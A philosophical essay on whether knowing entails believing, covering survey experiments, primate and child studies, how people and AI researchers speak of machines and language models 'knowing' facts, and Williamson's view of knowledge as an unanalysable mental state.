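They tested this in two ways, asking every participant about both knowledge and belief. One group got the original question but a new version of the story, in which the character seemed to have a thick belief. In the new versions, Karen tells her friends that she respects her parents but cannot deny the evidence, and Cassie barks out answers to help other dogs that are stuck. Another group read the original story but was asked whether the character thinks that p "at least on some level". They expected both groups to ascribe belief more often.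 With the changed question, they also expected very few people to ascribe knowledge but deny belief. They set the limit at 15 per cent, because in other surveys 10 to 20 per cent of people say that someone "knows" a falsehood. There were 329 participants for Karen's story and 322 for Cassie's.

| Version | Said she believes, or thinks at least on some level | Said she knows but does not believe or think it |
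|---|---|---|
| Karen, original | 11% | 37% |
| Karen, changed story | 61% | 29% |
| Karen, changed question | 66% | 12% |
| Cassie, original | 48% | 16% |
| Cassie, changed story | 66% | 16% |
| Cassie, changed question | 70% | 8% |

The changed stories are weak evidence for two senses of belief. Karen's new speech makes it sound as though she has changed her mind about the earth, so more people say that she believes it. Even then, 29 per cent said that she knows but does not believe, and the share who said this about Cassie did not fall.

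Adding "at least on some level" to the question about belief may make people more willing to ascribe any mental state, so Buckwalter and colleagues also added it to the question about knowledge. Among 64 new participants, 80 per cent said that Karen knows on some level and 81 per cent that she thinks so on some level, while 8 per cent ascribed only the knowledge. With the plain question, 47 per cent had said that she knows. The entailment thesis therefore still holds up when both questions include the phrase, but the phrase clearly makes people more willing to ascribe knowledge too. Replacing "believe" with "think" is not enough on its own to make most people ascribe the belief. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked whether Juliet, Jamie and Ben "think" the fact in question, 39 per cent said yes, against 34 per cent for "believe".

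Another worry is that thinking something "on some level" might include merely guessing it. To test this, Buckwalter and colleagues described Sloan, who has never been to an astronomy class and picks the right value for the gravitational constant at random. Only 28 per cent said he thinks, at least on some level, that his answer is right, not significantly more than the 23 per cent who said he believes it. So people do not apply the phrase to just anything. When the changed question was asked about God, only 7 per cent ascribed knowledge and denied thin belief, as expected.

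These experiments make it plausible that people will ascribe some undemanding mental state whenever they ascribe knowledge. They are weaker evidence that this state is what people ordinarily mean by "belief". When Buckwalter and colleagues asked the same people about both, 52 per cent said that Karen thinks on some level that the earth goes round the sun, but only 20 per cent said that she believes it.

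### The same surveys in Korean and Mandarin

To test whether the pattern was specific to English, Kim and Yuan, in *Cross-cultural Convergence of Knowledge Attribution in East Asia and the US*, translated the stories about Kate, Juliet and Jamie and gave them to 159 Korean speakers and 613 Mandarin speakers in mainland China. Each person again read one story and answered one question. In both languages, significantly more people said that the character knew than that the character believed, and the gap did not differ significantly between the stories.

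Translation complicates the Korean results because the word used for "know" can also mean "believe", even when the belief is false. The researchers consider this use less common, and note that if people had generally taken the word to mean "believe", the two questions should have received similar answers. They describe their evidence as moderate because South Korea and China are neighbouring industrialised societies, and the same pattern might not appear everywhere.

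Turri and Park (2022), in *Knowledge and belief in Korean*, also found that Koreans tend to attribute knowledge without attributing belief. People did not base their judgement of what someone knows on a judgement of what that person believes. When they made both judgements together, they based the judgement about belief on the one about knowledge.

In *Does Knowledge Entail Belief?*, Park combines a Korean experiment with evidence from biology, psychology and philosophy and concludes that the entailment thesis is false. Surveys alone could not establish this, because the thesis is about knowing, not about the word "know". Whales were not fish even when most people called them fish. Ordinary usage matters more here than it does for whales, since both Radford and his critics appealed to it and we cannot examine knowledge physically as we can a whale. But competent speakers can still misapply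 a word. Few philosophers would give up the idea that knowledge requires truth because one person in ten says that somebody "knows" a falsehood, though an answer is harder to dismiss as a mistake when half of those asked give it.

The surveys therefore count against the claim that the entailment thesis is obvious to every competent speaker. They do not refute the claim that the thesis holds for thin belief, though that claim still needs an argument. Buckwalter and colleagues argue that knowing that p is one way of taking p to be true, and that thin belief requires only taking p to be true, so knowing is a form of thin belief.

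Buckwalter and colleagues also describe thin belief as representing and storing something as information, which is roughly what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel already grant to Kate. So she may have a thin belief even if, as a critic might object, information can guide what someone does without the person taking anything to be true.

### Recognising knowledge before recognising belief

Turri and Park's finding that judgements about knowledge come first fits a wider claim by Phillips and colleagues. In *Knowledge before belief* (2020), they argue that recognising what others know is a more basic ability than recognising what they believe. Psychologists have usually assumed that we recognise knowledge by first recognising beliefs.

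Part of their evidence comes from other primates. In a 2011 experiment by Marticorena and colleagues, rhesus monkeys watched a person see an object go into one of two boxes. The monkeys looked longer when the person then reached into the wrong box, as if surprised. If the object had moved while the person could not see it, the monkeys looked equally long whichever box the person chose. They seemed to expect a person who knows where an object is to reach for it there, but had no expectation about where a person with a false belief would reach. Young children typically first understand that someone who has not looked inside a box does not know what it contains, and only later that someone can be mistaken about its contents. Adults judge what someone knows more quickly than what someone believes.

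Phillips and colleagues also argue that what monkeys and children recognise in others really is knowledge. It applies only to truths, it involves more than true belief, and someone can recognise it in others without sharing it. For example, a child who has not looked in a box can tell that her mother, who has, knows what is inside. This counts against the simpler explanation that the child merely assumes everyone sees the world as she does.

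Some critics doubt that the monkeys recognise knowledge, since they could succeed just by keeping track of what others have seen. Kim and Yuan argue that if babies and monkeys share only a primitive concept of knowledge, it may be too simple to explain how adults judge complicated stories. Other critics point to experiments in which infants in their second year seem to expect people to act on false beliefs, which would mean that recognising belief also begins early. Researchers have had trouble reproducing the results of several of those experiments, so this objection is weaker than it once looked.

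Even if Phillips and colleagues are right, this does not show that anyone can know something without believing it, since knowledge can be more basic than belief and still entail it. But their evidence removes one possible reason for accepting the entailment thesis, namely that we can recognise knowledge only by first recognising a belief. If that were true, every case of knowledge we came across would already have looked to us like a case of belief.

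## Everyday and technical talk of machines that know

Buckwalter and colleagues left out the cash register because they were unsure what people mean when they say that a machine knows something. The same doubt applies to language models. People readily say that a chatbot knows the capital of France, and this is much of the reason it seems plausible that language models know many facts. But if people mean only that the chatbot can supply the word "Paris", they can say it knows the capital and still doubt that it has any beliefs.

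### Why "the computer knows" sounds natural

Suppose Anna and Ben share a car that recognises each driver's key and adjusts the seat for them. Anna gets in, the seat slides forward, and she says the car knows who is driving. It would be odd for her to say the car believes she is driving.

Grammar partly explains why we more readily say that machines know things than that they believe them. "Know" can take a question as its object, as in "she knows who is driving" or "she knows whether the door is locked", but "believe" cannot. We don't say that even a person "believes who is driving". With machines, we usually want to know whether they have the answer to some question, and only "know" lets us say that they do. A fair comparison uses "that" after both verbs. "The car believes that Anna is driving" still sounds odder than "The car knows that Anna is driving", but the contrast is smaller.

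It also matters whether the machine is right. If Ben borrows Anna's key and the seat pushes his knees into the dashboard, he won't say that the car knows Anna is driving. He will say that it thinks he is Anna. People use "think" of machines quite freely when something has gone wrong. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, even used "believe" in this way. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that it was too cold. (The real culprit was a stuck valve.)

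Finally, "believe" suggests conviction, as in religious or political belief, but "think" doesn't have to. That may be why "the car thinks" sounds better than "the car believes". It also fits Buckwalter and colleagues' proposal that "believe" often means thick belief.

### How "knowledge" became a technical word in AI

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to establish when mental words apply to machines. He imagined a customer complaining that a booking program knows she wants a seat to Boston and could reserve one, but won't. He held that such a description is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it.

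McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he made the claim partly to provoke. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), called it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers.

McCarthy held that the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be reasonably consistent, include obvious consequences of one another, change in response to what the machine detects, and make sense of its behaviour as the pursuit of goals. He also held that we should ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we should ascribe none to a stone. Complexity was not his test, since he found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, which are more complex than thermostats. He applied both "know" and "believe" to machines,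 so his usage does not support the idea that a machine might know things without believing them.

Allen Newell gave "knowledge" a more exact meaning in *The Knowledge Level* (1981). He proposed describing a system by its knowledge and goals, while ignoring how its program works. Such a description predicts what the system will do through what he called the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. He defined knowledge as whatever we have to ascribe to the agent for this principle to predict its behaviour. When AI researchers say that a theorem-proving program knows the distributive law, they mean that something in the program holds the law and helped select the program's action because the law was relevant to the goal.

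This differs from ordinary knowledge in two ways. One is that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. If we are willing to say that it knows the statements L₁, …, Lₙ, then for any p:

if L₁, …, Lₙ together entail p, the agent knows that p

Philosophers have often pointed out that no human meets this standard. Newell replied that the knowledge level is an approximation, which works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms but badly for predicting what they can work out from a new set of axioms.

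The other difference is that Newell's knowledge need not be true. He explained that AI treats all knowledge as liable to error, and uses "belief" only informally, when falsehood is the main concern. He conceded that, from a philosopher's point of view, AI deals only in belief systems. AI's long habit of talking about knowledge therefore does not by itself show that machines know without believing, since "knowledge" in Newell's sense is closer to what philosophers call belief than to what they call knowledge.

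Engineers also speak of a "knowledge base", a store of facts in a fixed format such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). A user can query it by leaving a gap, as in (Dante, born-in, X). In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether a language model could be used in the same way. They turned the stored facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had each model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing word correctly.

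This definition requires truth, since a model gets no credit for a wrong word. But it drops Newell's requirement that the information guide an agent towards its goals. Petroni and colleagues regarded their scores as a lower bound on what the models know, because a model that fails on one wording of a sentence may succeed on another.

The scores can also be too high. A model might get some birthplaces right by naming a city where many people were born. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of such tests, reports that BERT, the model that did best in the original study, could guess some answers from superficial clues in the wording. Its accuracy fell sharply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes two such changes, inserting a "not" and putting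 a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___".

If a model fills both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", it has probably learned that "birds" and "fly" often appear together, not that birds fly. BERT dates from 2018 and is far weaker than current models, so we can infer little about them from its failures. But those failures do show that filling a gap correctly is not enough for knowledge in the ordinary sense, which excludes lucky guesses.

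### What people now say about AI

Mackiewicz, Aune and colleagues checked whether journalists write about AI as if it had a mind, as commentators often complain. They searched a large body of text for "AI" and "ChatGPT" together with mental verbs such as "needs", "learns", "understands" and "knows". Mackiewicz told News From The States that these pairings were less common than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. She added that phrases like "ChatGPT knows" seem to treat the system as human only on the surface. This is clearest for "needs", since "AI needs electricity" does not imply a mind any more than "the car needs petrol" does.

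A study of news coverage, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, points to the same conclusion. Of the articles mainly about language models, 45.5 per cent presented the technology as an agent, something that acts, but only 8.8 per cent did so in explicitly mental terms. Writers evidently find it easy to describe a chatbot as acting without describing what goes on in its mind. However, counting phrases cannot establish what a writer meant by "knows", and published articles may not reflect how people talk at home.

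In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults in November 2024 to rate, from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things. They then grouped the capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. "Knowing things" fell into a group they called cognitive, along with remembering, reasoning and doing computations, while "holding beliefs" fell into a group they called emotional, along with having free will, intentions and self-awareness.

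In August 2025 they asked 604 new participants about five cognitive capacities, including knowing, and five emotional ones, including believing. The cognitive capacities received an average rating of 5.22 and the emotional ones 2.19, though the gap between knowing and believing alone could be smaller or larger. The grouping is more informative, because people seem to have judged "holding beliefs" much as they judged free will and self-awareness. This suggests that they took it to mean much more than storing information. If so, the survey shows that people separate knowledge from thick belief, but not whether they would also deny that a language model has thin beliefs.

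Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious. When these people say that a chatbot knows something, they may mean exactly what they mean when they say it of a friend.

### Three things a speaker might mean

Someone who says that the car knows Anna is driving, but does not think that machines have rich inner lives, could mean one of three things. They could mean that the car literally knows this without believing it. They could be speaking loosely and mean that the car carries the information that Anna is driving, much as a tree's rings carry information about its age. Or they could mean that the car literally knows this and therefore has a thin belief, in the sense that it represents Anna as the driver and stores this as information.

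We can try to tell these readings apart by seeing what else the speaker is prepared to say.

| What we ask or tell the speaker | Knowledge without belief | Carries the information | Knowledge with thin belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car was wrong | Withdraws "knows", and does not say "it thought so" | Withdraws "knows", unless they only meant that the car has a record | Withdraws "knows", and says "it thought so" |
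| "It knows whether Anna is driving, and she is. So does it know that she is?" | Yes | May hesitate | Yes |
| "Does it really know?" | Yes | "Well, it detects her key" | Yes |
| "Does it think so, at least on some level?" | No | "Only in a manner of speaking" | Yes |

The test of error relies on the fact that "know" is factive. A piece in Communications of the ACM concludes that we cannot simply treat what chatbots tell us as knowledge, since they, like people, tell us falsehoods as well as truths. A speaker who goes on saying that a machine "knows" something false is probably using the word in something like Newell's sense. Most of us, like Ben, switch to "thinks". That switch counts against the idea that we ordinarily credit machines with knowledge but no belief. The car registers Anna's key in the same way whether or not Anna is holding it. If it thinks that Anna is driving when it is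 wrong, it is hard to see why it would not think so when it is right. But Ben may also be speaking loosely when he says that the car "thinks", so the test does not rule out the reading on which the car only carries information.

The test with "whether" goes back to another of McCarthy's examples. Suppose someone cuts the wires between a thermostat and the furnace. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this might help whoever has to mend it. On the usual understanding:

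S knows whether p if and only if either p is true and S knows that p, or p is false and S knows that not-p

So if the room is too cold, the thermostat knows that it is too cold. Some people will accept the first description but hesitate over this one, which seems to credit the thermostat with a thought about coldness. McCarthy himself did not think that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". People who hesitate probably took the first description to mean only that the thermostat's state depends on the temperature. They will probably hesitate less over a chatbot, because a chatbot can put the fact into words.

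Shevlin distinguishes between ironic and unironic descriptions of machines. A description is ironic when we do not mean it literally, as when we talk about the motives of a character in a novel, and unironic if we would sincerely stand by it when prompted. Shevlin warns that the line is not always sharp and that users may be unsure how seriously they mean what they say.

Pressing people on whether a machine "really" knows something raises other problems. The word "really" makes people more cautious about attributing knowledge of any kind, even to their friends, so a fair test would ask the same question about a person. People may also retract a remark they meant literally because of a theory about machines. They may have read that chatbots only predict words, and perhaps come across Murray Shanahan's warning against saying that chatbots know things. It is also easy to change what people say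 about language models. In the 2024 study, Chen and colleagues found that participants who had watched a video of under five minutes presenting the systems as companions gave them an average of 5.00 for cognitive capacities, against 4.47 for everyone else. For emotional capacities, the averages were 2.15 and 1.62.

### How far usage can settle the matter

Knowledge with no belief of any kind fits ordinary talk least well of the three readings, because people readily say that a machine "thinks" something when it is wrong. Choosing between the other two is harder. In a useful experiment, researchers would describe a machine that gets something right, ask the same people whether it knows this and whether it thinks so on some level, and then challenge both answers.

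If "knows" simply meant "carries the information", as the loose reading says, it should sound fine to say that an encyclopedia knows that Paris is the capital of France, but it sounds odd. McCarthy suggested that a program might have to treat books as having a "passive" kind of knowledge, but that is a technical proposal and not how people talk. The encyclopedia has no way of using the information it carries, whereas the car and the chatbot do. Newell made a similar point when he insisted that knowledge requires processes as well as stored data.

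We could repair the loose reading by saying that a machine "knows" something when it stores the information and can use it to guide what it does. But this is almost exactly what Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel take knowledge to be in human beings. On their view, someone who says this about the car is speaking literally. A philosopher who thinks knowledge requires more will disagree, even if both sides agree about everything ordinary speakers say and would say when pressed. We need an account of what knowledge is to decide between them.

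## Knowledge as a mental state that cannot be analysed

In *A State of Mind*, a chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson (2000) denies that anyone can define knowing as belief plus further conditions. He holds that knowing is a state of mind in its own right, as believing and hoping are. If he is right, we have no list of conditions to check a language model against, but the model would still need a mind to know anything.

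### Why knowing might have no analysis

After Gettier, each attempt to repair the definition of knowledge met a new counterexample, and the definitions grew longer. In 1967, for example, Alvin Goldman proposed that the fact must cause the belief. This explains why Smith lacks knowledge, since Brown's being in Barcelona did not cause Smith's belief. But suppose a driver passes the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The barn causes her belief that it is a barn, yet she seems too lucky to know it.

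Williamson treats this record as evidence that no such definition is correct. On its own it is modest evidence, since the right definition may be hard to find, but he also gives reasons not to expect one. We cannot define every concept by simpler ones, or defining would never end. "Bachelor", which has a neat definition, is unusual, and attempts to define "means" and "causes" have gone no better than attempts to define "knows". A long, patched-up definition would also make it hard to see why we care so much whether people know things. Williamson (2022) adds in *Where Did It Come From?* that if we carried such definitions in our heads, we could hardly use the words they define.

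Many people expect a definition because they already have part of one. Knowledge requires truth and perhaps belief, so it seems that we need only find what is missing. Williamson calls this a fallacy, as the example of dogs and animals suggested. His own example is that everything red is coloured. Let F be "is red" and G "is coloured". We are looking for a condition H such that

F ⇔ G ∧ H

We can always make this true by letting H be "is red if coloured" (G → F). But that is uninformative, because H then contains the concept we wanted to define, and there seems to be no suitable H without it.

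We sometimes explain a necessary condition in terms of the thing it is necessary for. Being an ancestor is necessary for being a parent, but we explain ancestry as a chain of parents and children rather than parenthood as ancestry plus something else. Similarly, belief could be necessary for knowledge even if we understand belief in terms of knowledge.

These comparisons show only that knowledge need not have an analysis. Knowledge also differs from red in that we can say a good deal about what separates it from merely true belief, including what caused the belief, how reliable the source was and what reasons the person had. Nothing similar separates red things from other coloured things. Williamson accepts that he has to explain why these factors matter, and he suggests that some mental states have an essential history. For example, a person remembers an event only if the event led to the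 memory in the right way. Williamson admits that this explanation is only a sketch.

Aidan McGlynn, a critic of knowledge-first epistemology, has questioned the inference from the claim that we cannot analyse knowledge to the claim that we should use it to explain other things. Williamson agrees that this inference needs further support. He thinks most interesting concepts lack an analysis, so lacking one does not make knowledge special.

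### The most general factive mental state

Williamson's positive account starts from language. Words such as "know", "see" and "remember", when followed by "that", typically express factive mental states. He calls such a word a factive mental state operator. It works grammatically like a verb, typically has a living thing as its subject, and meets four conditions:

- It is factive. "She remembers that it rained" entails that it rained.
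- It describes a state, not a process. We can say "She is proving that there are infinitely many primes", but not "She is knowing that there are infinitely many primes".
- It ascribes an attitude to a proposition, which the subject must therefore grasp. Someone with no concept of chess can see Olga playing chess, but cannot see that Olga is playing chess.
- Its meaning is not built up from the meanings of parts.

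The last condition excludes an invented verb that means "believe truly", but it allows some phrases of more than one word, such as "could feel". "She could feel that the bone was broken" means that she knew this by touch, not that she had an ability to feel something. It entails that the bone was broken, whereas "She felt that the bone was broken" does not.

Williamson proposes that "know" is the most general of these operators. If Φ is any factive mental state operator, then

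"S Φs that p" entails "S knows that p"

Seeing that it is raining is a way of knowing that it is raining, and remembering that it rained is a way of knowing that it rained, just as being red or being green is a way of being coloured. Anyone who knows something knows it in some particular way, just as anything coloured has some particular colour, though we may have no word for that way of knowing.

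This is enough to single out knowing. Suppose that another factive mental state operator, "schnow", were also entailed by every such operator. Schnowing something would then entail knowing it, because every such operator entails "know". Knowing something would also entail schnowing it, because "know" is itself such an operator. The two words would therefore apply in exactly the same cases. Williamson thus characterises knowing without dividing it into parts or mentioning belief.

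Critics look for factive mental states that are not knowledge. Turri argues that one can perceive that something is so without knowing it, and concludes that knowing is not the most general factive attitude. In one kind of case, you look out of the window at the rain, but a doctor has wrongly told you that you have taken a drug that makes people hallucinate rain, so you reasonably stop believing that it is raining. If you still see that it is raining, then seeing that something is so is not always a way of knowing it. Williamson answers that you see the rain but do not see *that* it is raining, because you do not know that what you see is rain. This answer is consistent, but it will mainly appeal to people who already think that seeing that something is so requires knowing it.

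*Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State* (2021) distinguishes this objection from another, which appeals to states that Williamson counts as knowledge but that do not involve belief. Such a state would be a more serious problem for him, because it would make the entailment thesis false on his own account of knowledge. This would happen if, for example, seeing that it is raining is a way of knowing it, and you can see that it is raining without believing it.

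Williamson finds the entailment thesis less obvious than the rule that knowledge requires truth, but he thinks the case of the unconfident examinee is too unclear to refute it. He also considers a variation in which she has learned the wrong dates and repeats them just as hesitantly. She would not know them, but she would be in a state at least somewhat like belief, and she is also in that state when her dates are right.

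He has a better argument against the view that knowing excludes believing. If you tell me something, whether I come to know it may depend on whether you knew it. If knowing ruled out believing, whether I believe it would then also depend on whether you knew it, but it does not.

### Can a mental state depend on the world?

Most philosophers agree that knowing involves a mental state, belief, but deny that knowing is itself one. Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, explains their view by comparing knowledge with intentional homicide, which requires an intention, which is mental, and a death, which is not, so it is not purely mental. On the standard view, knowledge similarly combines belief with truth and whatever else it requires.

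Williamson agrees that believing truly is a mixture of this kind, since no mental state is both necessary and sufficient for believing truly that it is raining. He holds that there is such a state for knowing that it is raining, namely knowing it. He further argues against analysis on the grounds that truth is not a mental concept, so a definition that includes it cannot capture a purely mental concept. But that argument works only for someone who already accepts that knowing is purely mental.

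One objection to counting knowledge as a mental state is that we can tell what mental states we are in, but not always whether we know something. When Lincoln dies, a citizen who has not heard the news stops knowing that Lincoln is President, but cannot notice the change. Williamson replies that we can fail to notice other mental states too. Someone may feel indifferent about a match and realise only from their disappointment at the result that they had been hoping for a different one.

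Another objection is that knowing is not a mental state because it depends on what is outside the person. Williamson points out that believing does too. If tigers had never evolved, and people just like us used the word "tiger" for another species that looked the same, someone there could be exactly like you on the inside, but her beliefs would be about the other species. Content externalists, who hold that what our thoughts are about depends partly on our surroundings, still count belief as mental.

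Elizabeth Fricker, in *Is knowing a state of mind?* (2009), resists the move from belief to knowledge on the grounds that externalism about what we think does not commit us to externalism about the attitude we take to it. In his later paper Williamson grants that neither view entails the other, but sees no good motive for accepting only one. Yet there does seem to be a motive, because what our general beliefs are about usually depends on a long history of dealing with things around us, while knowledge can end in an instant. A gunshot in a distant theatre can end the citizen's knowledge, and it is odd to say that it changed his state of mind before any news reached him.

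Nagel suggests that this sense of oddness is an illusion. We tend to feel that a falling object moves because of some force within it, even though our expectations about its fall take gravity into account. Similarly, we judge what people know by noticing where they are looking and what blocks their view, and then feel that their knowledge lies wholly inside them. This gives us a reason to distrust the feeling, but not yet a reason to think that knowing is a mental state.

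### Why knowing is not an inner part plus an outer part

*Knowledge and Its Limits* also contains an argument that knowing is not a compound of something inside the person and something outside. Call a condition C composite if there is a condition N that concerns only the inside, and a condition E that concerns only the surroundings, such that

C ⇔ N ∧ E

If a composite condition holds in two situations, it must also hold in any situation that combines the subject's internal state from one with the surroundings from the other, because the internal condition N depends only on the internal state and the environmental condition E depends only on the surroundings.

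Knowing fails this test. Suppose it is three o'clock and Maya can see two clocks, both showing three. One works, and the other stopped at three on some earlier day. She trusts only one of them.

| Situation | Clock Maya trusts | Clock that works | Does she know it is three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kitchen | Kitchen | Yes |
| Second | Hall | Hall | Yes |
| Inside of the first, surroundings of the second | Kitchen | Hall | No |

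In the last situation, Maya's belief is still true, but only by luck. Knowing therefore cannot consist of an inner condition plus a separate outer condition.

The argument does not rule out other kinds of compound. Having a key that opens your front door fails the same test, since my key won't open your lock, but it is not a mental state. It depends on the key fitting the lock, just as Maya's case depends on the clock she trusts being the one that works. An analysis of knowledge can include this kind of relation between a person and their surroundings.

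Williamson also argues that believing, like knowing, is not composite, meaning that it cannot be separated into internal and external components. He concludes that the inseparability of these components in knowledge is no reason to prefer belief when explaining action. The philosophers Magnus and Cohen reply that the usual reasons for preferring belief never depended on its being composite.

### The burglar who searches all night

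If knowing is a mental state, we might expect it to explain what people do. Williamson imagines a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, even though his risk of being caught grows the longer he stays. The burglar stays because he knew that there was a diamond in the house.

It is a worse explanation, Williamson argues, that he truly believed there was one. Someone might have told him that the diamond was under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer in the study. He would then have had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house, but after finding nothing under the bed he would probably have given up. So, other things being equal,

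P(searches all night | knew) > P(searches all night | believed truly)

Knowledge is more robust here because it does not normally rest on a false assumption that a quick search would expose.

Magnus and Cohen answer that belief can explain the search better if we specify what kind of belief it was. A stubborn burglar might search even longer than one who knows, because misleading evidence can destroy knowledge but may not change a stubborn man's mind. A blog post, *Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009), supports the point by imagining an exact double of the burglar. The double is just as convinced, but a wildly improbable quantum event has made his belief false. He does not know that there is a diamond, yet he searches all night just as the burglar does. Once we hold the burglar's conviction fixed, knowledge seems to add nothing to the explanation of why he keeps searching.

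However, we seldom know exactly how convinced a burglar is or what he would do if the first hiding place were empty, and we learn something useful about both when we are told that he knew. Magnus and Cohen suggest that "a rational belief that will tend to survive scrutiny" would work just as well. Nagel warns that such additions to belief must not amount to knowledge under another name.

She also points out that the case for belief looks strongest over short periods. Janet wants to make a call and reaches into her handbag for her phone. She would do this whether she knew the phone was there or a pickpocket had just taken it without her noticing. But over the next minute her behaviour differs between the two cases, since she either makes the call or rummages around and realises that something is wrong. A defender of belief can explain this difference too, by saying that Janet has the same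 belief in different surroundings.

The burglar case makes it plausible that knowledge predicts what people will do over several hours better than true belief does. But it does not show that the burglar's knowledge caused anything that a full description of his beliefs would leave unexplained.

### What psychologists count as a mental state

Nagel's own case for Williamson's view starts from a disagreement between psychologists and philosophers. Psychologists who study how we understand other minds list knowledge as a mental state alongside belief and desire, while most philosophers leave it out. She argues that this is more than a difference in how they use words, since both sides accept the same typical cases of knowledge: seeing in good conditions, remembering, reasoning soundly and learning from a reliable informant. They disagree about whether the concept of knowledge or belief comes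 first.

The evidence that monkeys and children recognise knowledge before belief supports the psychologists' view. Williamson adds a 2019 experiment by Horschler, Santos and MacLean, in which rhesus monkeys watched a person see fruit go into one of two boxes. While something blocked the person's view, either the box holding the fruit opened and closed, or the fruit moved out and straight back in. The person then reached into the wrong box. The monkeys looked longer, as if surprised, only if the fruit had not moved.

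The fruit ended up in the same place both times, so the person would have had a true and reasonable belief about its location either way. The monkeys therefore do not seem to have been tracking true belief. They responded as if the person no longer knew where the fruit was once it had moved, even though it had moved back. The experimenters credit the monkeys only with tracking what someone is "aware" of. Williamson thinks this distinction between awareness and knowledge depends on assuming that knowledge must be built from belief.

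Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, concludes that the important distinction in understanding others is between states that can only be accurate, such as knowing, and states that can be accurate or inaccurate, such as believing. Butterfill (2013), in *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, allows that knowledge may be a mental state, but objects that Nagel draws selectively on studies of children to show that recognising belief depends on having a concept of knowledge. Cognition and Culture's *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* asks whether being factive is a property of mental states at all or only of verbs. If it is only a property of verbs, "know" might be a word we apply to ordinary beliefs that meet certain conditions, such as being true.

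We also can't assume that knowledge is a mental state just because the brain treats it as one. *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* defends a principle that would justify this inference. Nagel's comparison with falling objects shows why such a principle needs defending, since our natural ways of thinking can work well in practice and still mislead us about what is going on.

### What a machine would need in order to know

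Williamson includes "perhaps robots with AI" among the things that can know truths. But knowing is an attitude to a proposition, so only something that can have such attitudes can know anything.

Tree rings are an example of what this requirement excludes. They can show that a tree is eighty years old, in the sense of "show" that applies only if the tree is that old. But the rings have no attitude to that proposition, so they do not know it, and "show" is not a factive mental state operator here.

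Giving up the analysis of knowledge does not make it easier for a machine to count as knowing something. Williamson denies that meeting the three traditional conditions is enough for knowledge, but he still holds that knowledge requires truth and belief. Fierro and colleagues turn his view into a definition on which a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", which at the extreme could include everything it outputs. This is much too generous to be Williamson's view, because a model does not know the falsehoods it outputs, and it knows a truth only if it has the right attitude to it.

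If a model does know that Paris is the capital of France, Williamson's account implies that it knows this in some particular way. It may remember this from its training text, or training may produce a way of knowing that we have no word for yet, which his account allows because its list of ways of knowing is open-ended. But if remembering requires a certain kind of causal history, anyone who says the model remembers has to explain why training provides that history.

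Williamson says that anyone with an attitude to a proposition must grasp it, and so must have some minimal ability to deal with it rationally. This suggests a test for whether a model has attitudes. A model that grasps that Paris is the capital of France should be able to conclude that Lyon is not, and to recognise the same fact in different words. Current models do this easily, but a sceptic can still refuse to count their answers as evidence of grasp. If a model's words mean nothing, as *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* maintains, then the sentence "Lyon is not the capital" does not express a conclusion.

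Grasping a proposition is also not enough for knowing it, because we can grasp something that we only wonder about or imagine. Representing the world accurately is not enough either. *From task structures to world models* (2023) connects ordinary human knowledge with a world model, a set of mental representations whose structure matches the world's. A street map's structure also matches a city's, but the map has no attitudes. The proposal's important claim is that a knowledgeable person draws on the world model to give reliable answers.

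A better test would therefore look for a difference between attitudes to the same proposition. We could ask a model to suppose that France has moved its capital and parliament to Lyon and work out what would follow, then ask it to plan a real visit to the French parliament. A model that can tell supposing from taking something to be true should send the visitor to Paris, while one that merely continues the recent text might send them to Lyon. The test involves planning because, as Williamson notes, we characteristically rely on what we know when we decide what to do. Passing it in many varied cases would be good evidence of attitudes for anyone who identifies them by their role in reasoning, but not for someone who thinks they require consciousness.

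Williamson also conjectures that nothing could have a mind without a capacity for knowledge, because perceiving and remembering aim at knowledge and a creature could not do either without some ability to succeed. If he is right, anyone who grants that language models have minds must also grant that they have a capacity for knowledge, but can still deny that they know any particular fact.

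## Belief explained by way of knowledge

If knowledge is not belief with something added, we need another account of belief. Williamson proposes, roughly, that to believe p is to treat p as if one knew p. We start from how people treat the things they know, and say that they believe whatever they treat similarly.

### Treating something as if one knew it

Williamson first considered a different definition, on which we believe p if we have an attitude to p that we cannot tell apart from knowing. He gave two counterexamples. An animal with no concept of knowing may want there to be food nearby. Because it cannot think about knowing, it cannot tell this desire apart from knowing, so the definition wrongly implies that it believes there is food nearby. A woman who consciously takes a leap of faith knows that she does not know that there is a god, so the definition wrongly implies that she does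 not believe there is one.

The formula about treating handles these two cases better. The hungry animal does not act on the assumption that food is nearby, but the woman does act on the assumption that there is a god. An animal can also rely on something without having any concept of knowing, and presumably a machine could too.

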